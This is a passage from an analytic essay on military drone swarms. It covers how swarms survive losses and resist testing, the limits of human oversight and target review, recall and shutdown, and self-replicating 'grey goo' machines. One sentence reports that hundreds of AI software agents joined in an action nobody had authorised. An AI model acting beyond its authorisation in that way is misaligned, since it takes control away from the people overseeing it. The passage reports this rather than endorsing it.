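Most military swarms still need a person at some point. Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act* describes a 2026 trial in which drones found a target, requested a human operator's approval and then coordinated the rest of the mission themselves. Cutting the link to the operator would stop such an attack only if it were done before the approval.

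Swarms can survive heavy losses. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), researchers disabled up to two-thirds of a mixed group of flying and ground robots, and the remaining connected robots carried on with the mission. But even a swarm with no overall commander can depend on some members more than others. In the same study, when a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots connected through it lost contact with the main group.

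*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) finds similar limits in simulations where groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots collected objects while 20–60% of them developed gradually worsening faults. In open spaces, a robot with a failing motor had little effect on the others. It caused more trouble in narrow spaces, or when the robots had to keep a chain of links to a fixed point. The group's performance also suffered badly when too few working robots remained for the task.

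Random breakdowns are an easier test for a swarm than an enemy who chooses what to destroy. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that robots reorganised after losses in three kinds of task, but cautions that the tests do not guarantee performance in the worst case.

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of testing methods, describes a finding by the roboticists Winfield and Nembrini that a robot that partly fails can do more damage than one that stops working. In the line of four robots, for example, if robot 4 shuts down before the first round, the others stay at 10 m. If its receiver breaks but it keeps transmitting 64, its own value never changes, and the others gradually climb to 64 m.

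*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes measuring how failed robots affect a group by comparing it with a smaller group in which every robot works. If ten robots, two of which have failed, collect 70 objects while eight working robots collect 80, the group would do better without the two failed robots.

### Why testing cannot cover every case

Engineers can't always predict how a group will behave by testing a smaller one. The 2018 survey asks whether a result proved for n robots still holds when one is added or removed, and under the flocking rules above, it may not.

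Suppose the separation weight a is 100 times the cohesion weight c, with distances in metres. Two robots flying side by side settle 10 m apart, where the two effects cancel out. Three robots in a triangle settle about 14 m apart, because each is pushed away by both of the others but gets only one pull, towards their average position. If the robots can sense each other only up to 12 m, a pair stays together but three robots push one another out of range, a problem that an engineer who tested only pairs would miss.

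Adding robots can also make a group worse at its task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game in which players steered between 1 and 500 simulated robots to push an object through a maze. The researchers kept the group's total pushing force constant. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots, although the researchers had expected them to be faster with more.

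Testing every possible situation quickly becomes impossible as robots are added. Suppose each robot can be in only ten different states, far fewer than a real one. Ten robots then have 10 billion combinations, which a computer checking a million a second can test in under three hours. Twenty robots have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take the same computer about three million years.

Test flights cover only a tiny part of how small machines act together without a commander. *SwarmNxt* (2026) reports that four drones flew among obstacles for a total of 30 minutes without a collision. That is encouraging, but if collisions happened at random once every ten minutes on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 minutes.

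*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) recommends combining physical tests and simulations with model checking, in which software explores every state of a simplified model. This can find problems that test flights miss, but only if the model includes whatever causes them. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), researchers made 140 outdoor drone flights, including six by groups of eight, to improve collision-prevention software. They found that the software's success depended critically on how well its assumptions matched the actual aircraft.

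Unpredictable behaviour makes accidents more likely, which is especially worrying if the machines are armed. It also makes a swarm less useful to an attacker, who needs it to work reliably. Exhaustive testing gets harder as the number of machines grows, regardless of their size, so twenty uncrewed tanks would be as hard to test this way as twenty quadcopters with the same number of states.

### Identical software and broken links

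A swarm can lose a few members and keep going, but a fault they all share can stop the whole swarm. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about five drones fail in a typical attack, and the chance of losing more than twenty is less than one in a million. If instead all 100 run the same software and a shared fault disables them in 5% of attacks, the average number of failures is the same, but the defender escapes completely in those attacks. A shared fault may be worse for bystanders, because if the software mistakes a school bus for a military truck, all 100 drones can make the same mistake.

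Mixing different machines and software would make a swarm less exposed to shared failures, but it is harder to do. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC, a Chinese state-owned company that develops swarms, considers swarms of identical drones mature but says that coordinating different kinds of machine remains a challenge.

Coordination also depends on links that can break. If the link between robots 2 and 3 fails before the first round, the line splits into two pairs. One pair stays at 10 m, the other settles at 37 m, and neither can detect the disagreement. With the averaging rule, the group can still agree when links come and go, but only if the links that keep returning connect the whole group.

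Centralised links are more fragile than mesh networks. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a rival system whose robots communicated only through central access points. Two robots side by side could not communicate unless both were connected to an access point, which increased the risk of collision and was a particular problem in cities. Taranta and colleagues, most of whom work for the arms company Northrop Grumman, used a mesh network instead.

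Machines can also coordinate by watching each other. The Straits Times reports that Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours to show which drone should attack which target. If the first drone misses, the second takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn, and those behind it follow.

Coordinating by radio makes even a swarm of autonomous drones vulnerable to jamming. If the links fail and each drone can still find its own target, the drones can attack independently as a salvo, which is less efficient but still dangerous. Drones that relied on each other to find targets may not be able to attack at all.

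Researchers are trying to make swarms work without radio. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), for example, uses laser scanners instead, but very small drones can't carry the necessary sensors. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) tests its method on four Crazyflies, which are 27 g laboratory quadcopters, but a tracking system in the room had to measure the distances between them.

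### Swarm demonstrations, 2014–2022

In 2014, a Harvard team had 1,024 coin-sized robots called Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes on a flat surface. Each Kilobot communicated only with others nearby. In 2016, American fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each with a 30 cm wingspan. According to Altmann and Suter, the drones made decisions collectively and adapted their formation as they flew, and the group could repair itself after losing members. In 2017, China tested groups of 67 and 119 fixed-wing drones.

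Taranta and colleagues report a larger field test from November 2021, the final experiment of a US defence research programme, in which one user directed 84 small aircraft and 90 small ground vehicles. In 2022, a Chinese research team flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or a central computer. The Kilobot swarm had more members, but the forest flight was harder in other ways because the drones had to avoid trees and each other at speed, using only onboard equipment.

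Drone light shows involve far more aircraft than most of these tests, sometimes thousands, but they usually aren't swarms in the sense used here because a central computer works out each drone's path before take-off. If one drone drops out, it leaves a gap in the picture, whereas a true swarm would adjust. Similarly, a video of many military drones flying in formation doesn't show whether they are responding to each other.

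### The military record in 2025 and 2026

Several armed forces and companies have demonstrated swarms since the start of 2025. The entry below on Sweden comes from Gosselin-Malo (2025), *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, and the entry on India comes from Business Standard. The Straits Times is the source for the Ukrainian company Swarmer, and Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* is the source for the American company Auterion. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* and SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* are the sources for the two Chinese systems. The entry on the United Kingdom comes from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory.

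| Demonstration | Drones | Task | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, January 2025 | 10 | Fly in formation and relay video to troops | Demonstration video |
| Swarmer, Ukraine, September 2025 | 3 | One scout finds a target, two bombers attack it | Press reports of combat use |
| Auterion, United States, reported January 2026 | 3 | Hit three targets assigned by an operator | Company demonstration |
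| Chinese defence university, January 2026 | Over 200 | Divide up reconnaissance, decoy and attack roles | State television |
| Atlas, China, March 2026 | Up to 96 | Pick out a command vehicle among similar targets and attack | State television |
| India, June 2026 | Not given | Search an area and share out the work again when one drone leaves | The companies involved |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 8 | Trials of battlefield tasks over eight weeks | Government laboratory |

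The largest reported swarm sizes have the least evidence behind them. SlashGear notes that none of the claims about Atlas have been independently verified. One Atlas command vehicle can reportedly manage 96 drones, but that is not the number used in the test. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together, but its first reported combat success involved three.

The Indian trial was small, but it is fairly good evidence of coordination because the remaining drones divided up the search area again when one returned with a low battery. Auterion says its software does something similar in an attack. If one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The Swedish formation could have come from coordination between the drones or from a pre-written script. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports a more demanding test in September 2026, in which Lockheed Martin used drones to form a moving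 barrier against an opposing swarm. The company says the barrier held when some drones temporarily lost their connection.

We can learn little about swarming from the biggest attacks in Ukraine. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300–400 drones on a narrow part of the front on 13 March 2026. The Straits Times says swarms may have played a role, but the number of drones is just as consistent with a salvo or with hundreds of pilots. CETC itself warns against judging a swarm by the sight of hundreds of drones flying together, and lists resistance to jamming among the problems that still need work.

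Academic tests are smaller but give more detail about what the drones can do. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four quadcopters fly outdoors without an external positioning system, share their planned paths by radio and avoid other moving drones. The four drones in *SwarmNxt* avoid obstacles using their own cameras but need an external system to track their positions, because onboard methods are not yet accurate and fast enough for agile group flight. Together with the military trials, these results suggest that small swarms work but that reliable coordination among hundreds in combat remains unproven.

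### Large machines can follow the same rules

The flocking and averaging rules don't require small machines. A designer can keep the same formulas and choose larger distances for larger vehicles. Altmann and Suter note that most swarm tests use small aircraft but that bigger ones would also work, and Dstl says the technology in its trial could apply to ground vehicles and ships. Software agents can also coordinate without bodies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of them had joined in an action nobody had authorised.

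A larger machine may coordinate better than a small one because it can carry better equipment, such as the laser scanner and small PC on each outdoor quadcopter in the 2026 study. Small machines have the advantage mainly because people can afford and transport more of them, and coordination only helps an army that has more than one machine.

Robots can be too small to have the independence that makes a swarm hard to stop. Becker and colleagues explain that many micro- and nanorobots have too little computing power to act on their own, so an operator broadcasts one signal, such as a magnetic field, and every robot receives the same command. Switching off that signal disables the whole group. The salt-grain-sized robots announced in 2025 have on-board computers, which suggests that robots this small are beginning to overcome this limit.

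## How many machines a person can oversee

A swarm can divide work without a commander, but a responsible owner still needs people to choose its task, watch it and stop it if something goes wrong. The earlier formula for the size of an attack included f, the number of machines each person can direct, which robotics researchers call fan-out.

### Fan-out

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to give it new instructions. Taranta and colleagues use a formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

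fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a machine can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or the number of machines one person can oversee, is 300/30 + 1 = 11. After dealing with the first machine, the person has 300 seconds to deal with ten others before the first needs help again.

This is close to what people have managed in practice. Taranta and colleagues cite research in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots at once. They also report that operators could supervise only a few aircraft when the aircraft couldn't plan routes or avoid obstacles by themselves. The formula gives a similar result, a fan-out of only three, for a machine that needs help after 60 seconds.

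The formula assumes that the machines need help one after another, but real ones may need it at the same moment. If both times vary randomly around their averages, then by standard queueing theory each of the 11 machines waits about a minute on average each time it needs help. The person also needs time to work out what each machine has been doing. If that takes ten seconds, the interaction time rises to 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 8.5.

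People can direct far more machines by commanding groups. If one 30-second instruction sets ten machines to work for 300 seconds, the same person can direct 11 groups, or 110 machines. The effort then depends on the number of instructions rather than machines. This works only if the machines can handle the details themselves. Taranta and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an operator makes two vehicles push a box together. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight, so two vehicles take more than twice the effort of one.

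### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Northrop Grumman's team ran the 174-vehicle test described earlier at the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the other team, led by the defence research company Raytheon BBN. That team used quadcopters and small ground robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

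The commander could not see the machines directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional map of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan of "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. The commander signaled the start of each phase and could add tactics during the mission. Software chose suitable machines nearby, which then found their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football.

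Some of the hundred robots were simulated. On 16 November, the team put 91 real machines in the launch area, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated machines, and the commander deployed 103 machines in all. The commander gave real and simulated machines the same kinds of orders, so the simulated ones are fair evidence about the work of commanding them, though they don't crash or get stuck behind each other.

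Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload with sensors. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded background noise. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the workload estimate crossed the overload threshold "frequently". It did so in eight of the 12 shifts they measured, but it rarely stayed above it for long. They classified only 377 of the 12,181 estimates, about 3%, as overload. At five seconds each, those add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

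On average, 3% of the estimates showed overload, but the rate was much higher in some short periods. On 16 November, while important visitors watched, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest overload came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. A commander who copes well 97% of the time may still be overloaded in an emergency, when their judgement matters most.

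The table compares six of the 12 shifts. The machine counts come from the briefings before each mission.

| Shift | Machines available | Commander | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 simulated | Second | 0% |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | First | 2.2% |
| 16 November | 91 real, 30 simulated | Second | 7.7% |
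| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | Second | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | First, sharing command with the second | 0% |

Overload does not rise steadily with the number of machines. The highest percentage of overload came with only 26 machines, and the commander measured in the largest exercise showed none, although a colleague was sharing the work. The commanders blamed overload on having to pick individual machines for a task instead of letting the software choose. On one shift, the first commander had to launch only the simulated quadcopters from a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger people working near the real ones. The same commander also described "flying blind" when position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

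The exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload from an average in a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. This could hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. Stress also raises heart rate, which probably made some of the scores too high. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and results from two experts can't show how an ordinary soldier would cope.

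Both commanders relied on other people to watch for accidents, change batteries and keep the equipment running. Taranta and colleagues found that their own team needed five roles. A commander planned the mission, one operator directed all 174 machines, an engineer looked after the network and faulty robots, and an officer organised the field staff who launched and recovered the machines.

### Watching a swarm that changes size

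Machines break down, run out of power or join a mission late, so the number a person has to watch may change suddenly. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies with 34 people to test how such changes affect the operator's workload (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*).

Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. The drones came in four colours, and partway through each clip one drone disappeared. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the group size stayed the same or changed by two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched groups of 8 to 24, and the size changed by up to 16.

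Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on how often people gave the right colour, but they affected how hard people found the task. After an increase of two drones, people usually rated their workload the same as or lower than when the previous group had been the same size. After a decrease of two, they usually rated it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people ease into larger groups and take time to recover from them.

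Larger changes had the opposite pattern. People became less accurate when the group grew by eight drones and more accurate when it shrank by eight, but the effect on workload largely disappeared. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level. It moved less than it did after smaller changes, but they say the results support their prediction because a big change "shocks" people into starting afresh. They report no significance tests, and the idea that people start afresh needs a study designed to test it.

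A seven-second colour test is also very different from supervising a real mission. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could detect most missing drones, leaving people to set tasks and deal with unexpected problems. The accuracy results are still a reason to worry about sudden reinforcements, because an operator coping with eight drones may miss more after eight others arrive.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, in which six professional drone pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers tested how well the pilots knew what was happening. The pilots kept track of five to ten drones. With more, they began to wait for warnings and deal with problems as they arose.

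This is consistent with the OFFSET result, because the OFFSET commanders could complete a mission without knowing what each machine was doing, while Xu and colleagues tested that kind of knowledge. Relying on warnings can work well if the software detects its own problems, but a drone that has chosen the wrong target with high confidence may not send a warning.

Better controls can reduce the effort. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered a group through a helper robot, as a farmer moves sheep with a dog. They rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 with direct remote control. This reduction of about 19% is useful but much smaller than the gain from one order that sets ten machines to work.

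Software can also decide which machine a person should look at. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a program on people's choices about which of a few robots to help, then used it to choose among 12 robots in a video game. Twelve participants did significantly better with this help than without it. But a person who sees only the robots the program selects depends on it to detect trouble. In tests with a simulated user, the program picked the same robot as the user 79% of the time, so it would sometimes have sent a person to the wrong one.

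### Directing a group or judging each decision

A person can direct a group of machines without judging any of their decisions. "Search the northern half of the town" is one order whether ten or a hundred machines carry it out. But if each machine needs approval before it attacks, a person has to review every request.

OFFSET mostly tested a person's ability to direct the machines. Printed square codes stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the machines looked up each code in a list, so nobody had to decide from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues say that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. They also report that live video was of little use outdoors because picture quality was poor and radio capacity was limited, and that machines inside buildings could not send any video.

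The number of people needed to review every proposed target is

reviewers = n × r × t

where n is the number of machines, r is how often each proposes a target, and t is the time a person takes to judge one. If 200 machines each propose a target every ten minutes, a new proposal arrives every three seconds. At 30 seconds per review, this takes ten people working without a break. One large aircraft that proposes targets at the same rate needs a twentieth of one person's time.

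The next table changes the assumptions, keeping the review time at 30 seconds.

| Machines | Proposals to review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 large aircraft | 1 every ten minutes | 0.05 |
| 200 small aircraft | 20 a minute | 10 |
| 200 large aircraft | 20 a minute | 10 |
| 1 large aircraft watching a busy area | 20 a minute | 10 |
| 200 small aircraft, each target seen by ten of them and duplicates merged | 2 a minute | 1 |
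| 10,000 small aircraft | 1,000 a minute | 500 |

The number of reviewers depends on the number of proposals, so 200 large aircraft need as many reviewers as 200 small ones. A single large aircraft with powerful sensors could keep ten people busy. Small machines need more reviewers only because owners can afford more machines and each machine may make its own proposals.

Merging duplicate proposals can save a lot of work. In an underground robot competition, the software described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) combined reports of similar objects in similar places. One person then checked the combined reports and could correct them before sending them to the judges. With weapons, software might merge two people standing close together, so that approval to attack one covers both.

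Ten reviewers is also an optimistic minimum, because proposals don't arrive exactly every three seconds and a team that is always busy can't clear a backlog. If arrivals and review times vary randomly, 11 reviewers keep the average wait to about 20 seconds, and 12 cut it to about seven. Keeping 12 reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 36 people.

An army short of staff might give the whole job to one person, who would have three seconds for each decision. That person would still approve every attack, but would have little chance of noticing a mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in disaster response, argues that meaningful control depends on conditions such as what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, and whether people can contest and override its decisions. By that standard, a person with three seconds and a blurred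 picture would not have meaningful control.

An attacker who ignores such standards needs no reviewers, so the cost of careful oversight falls on the people most willing to follow rules.

### Limits, recall and automatic shutdown

Instead of approving each attack, people can set limits before launch or keep a way to stop the machines afterwards. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of human control with human command, arguing that it is paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then hold back their abilities so that a person can control them. The idea of command fits how the OFFSET commanders worked, but a commander can only delegate decisions that the machines can make reliably.

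The forms of control below need different amounts of human attention, and a broken radio link affects each one differently.

| Form of control | What a person decides | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Whether to attack each target | The machine must hold back or attack without approval |
| Limits on area, time and target type | The conditions, before launch | The limits still apply, but nobody can change them |
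| Recall | When to end the mission | The order doesn't arrive |
| Automatic shutdown | How long a machine may go without contact | The machine stops working |

Limits set before launch need the least attention, because one person can apply the same limits to any number of machines. But the number of decisions left to the machines grows with the size of the group. In a 30-minute mission, one aircraft that finds a possible target every ten minutes makes three decisions, while 200 such aircraft make 600. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the single aircraft makes an average of 0.15 mistakes and the group makes an average of 30.

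Each limit also depends on the machine measuring or recognizing something correctly. A limit on area works only if the machine can locate itself, which is harder when someone jams satellite navigation. A limit on target type depends on the recognition software. A time limit depends on a clock, which is much more reliable. A small battery also limits flight time, although a machine could land and wait with its motors off. Large aircraft that can stay up for a day need a stricter rule. If a school bus drives into the permitted area after the link has failed, nobody can redraw the boundary.

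A second program can check each action against such limits before the machine carries it out. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that works this way and has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Because the check is automatic, it could run on board without a link, and fatigue would not weaken it as the number of machines grew. It is good at enforcing a minimum height or a boundary line, but it can't enforce "do not attack someone who is surrendering" unless other software can recognise surrender.

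A supervisor can recall a machine only while the link to it works. In a field test by Ohradzansky and colleagues, robots explored tunnels beyond the range of their network. A supervisor could order them to stop or return home, but only connected robots could receive the order. The team extended the network with relay beacons, which helped but did not guarantee contact.

The OFFSET team had a more dramatic failure on 17 November. Soon after the commander launched a group of drones in strong wind, some of the older models began to fall out of the sky. Position reports weren't reaching the commander's display, and the commander couldn't issue new orders until the team fixed this. The first attempt to call the older drones home came about six minutes after the launch. No enemy was involved, and an enemy would have reason to make the problem worse.

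Automatic shutdown deals with lost links by stopping a machine that receives no signal for a set time. This gives up much of what armies want from autonomy, because an enemy can defeat the whole group by jamming it, just as with piloted drones. A longer delay makes the group harder to jam but leaves it unsupervised for longer. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels 1.2 km during a 60-second delay. The designer must also decide whether "stop" means landing, returning home or falling out of the air, which may not be safe over a crowd.

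Losing contact can also change how a swarm behaves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) raises the question of what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the swarm or the swarm's leader. It also warns that a swarm's "reasoning" may be too alien for people to oversee while the swarm is acting. A commander may see the swarm turn towards a village, not understand why, and have only seconds to decide whether to call it back.

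A cautious owner could combine these methods, for example by requiring approval while the link works and sending the machines home when it fails. This would keep a person in charge but make the machines much less useful against anyone who can jam the link. Whether armies accept that limitation depends more on how badly they want to win than on the machines' size.

### The crews of large uncrewed aircraft

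Taking the pilot out of a large aircraft doesn't necessarily reduce its crew. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone with a wingspan of about 20 m, normally has a remote crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. Keeping one in the air for 24 hours takes six people working eight-hour shifts, plus mechanics and the analysts who study its pictures.

The number of people needed per machine depends mainly on how much the machine does by itself, and it differs little between small and large drones. A piloted FPV drone needs at least one person for each flight, and US civil aviation rules limit a person to one small drone at a time unless the regulator grants a waiver. But Taranta and colleagues mention an earlier project in which two people controlled 50 aircraft, and the basic Shahed, a large drone, needs no pilot after launch.

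Crews are also easier to justify for an expensive aircraft. A two-person crew is a small part of the cost of a Reaper, which sells for tens of millions of dollars, but would cost far more than a $500 drone. Owners of cheap machines, large or small, therefore have a stronger reason to do without crews.

Small aircraft can need more people on the ground because they usually have short flight times. The OFFSET quadcopters flew for only 10 to 20 minutes per battery. Keeping 80 of them in the air with 15-minute flights would require 320 battery changes an hour, which at one minute each is work for more than five people. An attack drone that won't return needs no new battery, so the extra people are needed mainly for drones that search or keep watch.

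### Does the size of the machine matter?

The review formula doesn't include size, but size can affect the numbers that go into it. If a small camera's poorer picture doubles the time a person needs to judge each target, 200 machines need 20 reviewers instead of 10. If the picture doesn't show enough to judge the target, spending longer may not help, and the reviewer has to refuse or guess.

Small machines also have less time to wait for an answer. A drone that can fly for seven minutes uses 14% of its flight time if it waits one minute, while an aircraft that can fly for a day uses less than 0.1%. The owner of the small drone therefore has more reason to let it attack without approval.

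None of the experiments described here compared small machines with large ones under the same conditions. Size seems to have little direct effect on how many machines a person can oversee, because people supervise them through a display. An OFFSET commander saw similar symbols for real and simulated vehicles, and replacing a quadcopter's symbol with a bomber's would not by itself make the work harder. But a mistake with the bomber could be far more serious, so a commander might reasonably spend longer on each decision.

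Keeping track of the machines adds to an overseer's workload, on top of making decisions. The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study lost track of individual drones as the fleet grew, even though the drones flew themselves most of the time. The effort of tracking every machine grows in proportion to the size of the fleet, whereas reviewing targets depends on how many are proposed. Commanding a group as a whole can take almost no more effort for a hundred machines than for ten, until something goes wrong with one of them.

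Reviewing the targets proposed by a few hundred machines is harder than reviewing those of one large aircraft, but still feasible, because an army can find ten or twenty reviewers. A million machines proposing targets at the same rate would need 50,000 reviewers working at once. Almost no one could manage that, so approving each attack would no longer work as a safeguard. The same would be true of a million large aircraft, but nobody can afford that many.

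## Small machines that could copy themselves

Even the cheapest drones come from factories and cost money, so the earlier formula limited the size of an attack to M/a, the money available divided by the price of one machine. That limit would not apply to a small machine that built copies of itself from whatever lay around it, because it would need neither a factory nor a budget. The claim that small machines are a new kind of danger is strongest for machines like this, although nobody has built one.

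### Fifty doublings

If every machine makes one copy of itself in a time T, the total mass after a time t is

m = m₀ × 2^(t/T)

where m₀ is the starting mass. A billion tonnes is 10^15 grams, and 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, so one gram of machines would reach a billion tonnes after about 50 doublings. Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. The machines weigh about a tonne after 20 doublings and a million tonnes after 40. At 1,000 seconds per copy, all 50 doublings take 14 hours. At a year per copy, they take 50 years.

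The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised this arithmetic in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Drexler imagines a replicator that places a million atoms a second and copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. Working alone, it would build 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also make copies, there are over 68 billion after ten hours, and they weigh a ton in less than a day. The weight is plausible. Each replicator would contain a billion atoms, which weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kg if they are carbon, and reaching a tonne from there takes 65 or 66 doublings, or about 18 hours.

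However, Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, so it stops copying itself when the chemicals run out. The danger depends on whether a machine could find its own supplies outside the bottle.

### The "grey goo" warning

Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to consume almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days. People came to call this grey goo.

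Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a much wider audience in a magazine essay in 2000. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials, protected information and large-scale work, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might eventually require only knowledge. An individual or a small group could then start a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident, and self-copying would spread it. This goes further than Russell's argument about drones, in which an attacker still has to buy a million of them.

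Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. A campaign group called ETC then demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research (Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. Joy also doubted the defences, because he feared that a shield of defensive machines could attack living things, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

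### What would slow the copying down

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated how fast such machines could consume the living world. His simplest replicator, which has two arms and a basic computer, contains about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. With unlimited supplies and no delay in spreading, the descendants of one machine would use up all the carbon in living things in 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. In most of the paper, Freitas explains why they would take much longer.

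Energy is one limit on how many replicators could be built. Freitas estimates that building a kilogram of them would take about 100 MJ. An average square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which holds about 100 MJ of usable energy, enough to build 1 kg of replicators. It holds enough carbon for over 2 kg, so the energy would run out first. Sunlight adds at most 10 MJ on a clear day, enough for another 100 g. But even if the energy ran out halfway, most of the living things would still die.

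The machines could also run short of particular elements. The designs Freitas considered are about 4–8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is 0.2% sulphur. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Copying errors are another limit. If a single misplaced atom ruins a machine, a 70-million-atom replicator that misplaces one atom in 100 million will make working copies about half the time. If it misplaces one in 10 million, fewer than one copy in a thousand works, and the population needs about 760 rounds of copying to double. Real machines could probably tolerate some mistakes, but working faster makes them hotter and less accurate. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor that is wrong 0.2% of the time at 27 °C and 3% of the time at 227 °C.

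Freitas considers waste heat a tighter limit on speed than energy or materials. A warmer planet radiates more heat, and in his simple model an Earth 4 °C warmer could get rid of about 10^16 watts from the machines. Spending 100 MJ on every kilogram of the world's 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter would release 5 × 10^23 joules, so the time needed is

5 × 10^23 J ÷ 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 19 months, which Freitas gives as roughly 20. Faster machines would heat the Earth more and be easier to notice.

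This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Carbon makes up only about 23% of living matter, so if the 100 MJ applied only to each kilogram of finished machine, the time would fall to between four and five months. Drexler has suggested that an ideal process might waste only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the machines' surroundings. Freitas knew of no design that could come close to this.

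Heat would also be a late warning. In one of Freitas's examples, it begins to slow the machines only when their total weight reaches about 50 million tonnes. If nothing else held it back, one replicator that doubled every 100 seconds would produce that weight of machines in under three hours. But wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from a single place, so the early growth would be concentrated in one area and make it very hot. Releasing them from 10,000 places would shorten the spread to six hours. Freitas's quickest scenario for small machines therefore depends on large ones, since he imagines fast aircraft carrying them to distant sites.

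Slower machines would give off less heat, but living things would have time to grow back. Freitas estimates that the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth. At 10% a year, his model implies warming of only about 0.6 °C. People might mistake this for ordinary climate change, but they would have years to find the machines in soil and water samples.

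Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined. That seems optimistic for the fastest machines, since defenders would also need a response ready within hours. He argues more convincingly that an accident is unlikely. A machine able to consume every kind of living thing would need a very complicated design, so one is unlikely to escape from a laboratory that wasn't trying to build it.

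### Drexler's reply in 2004

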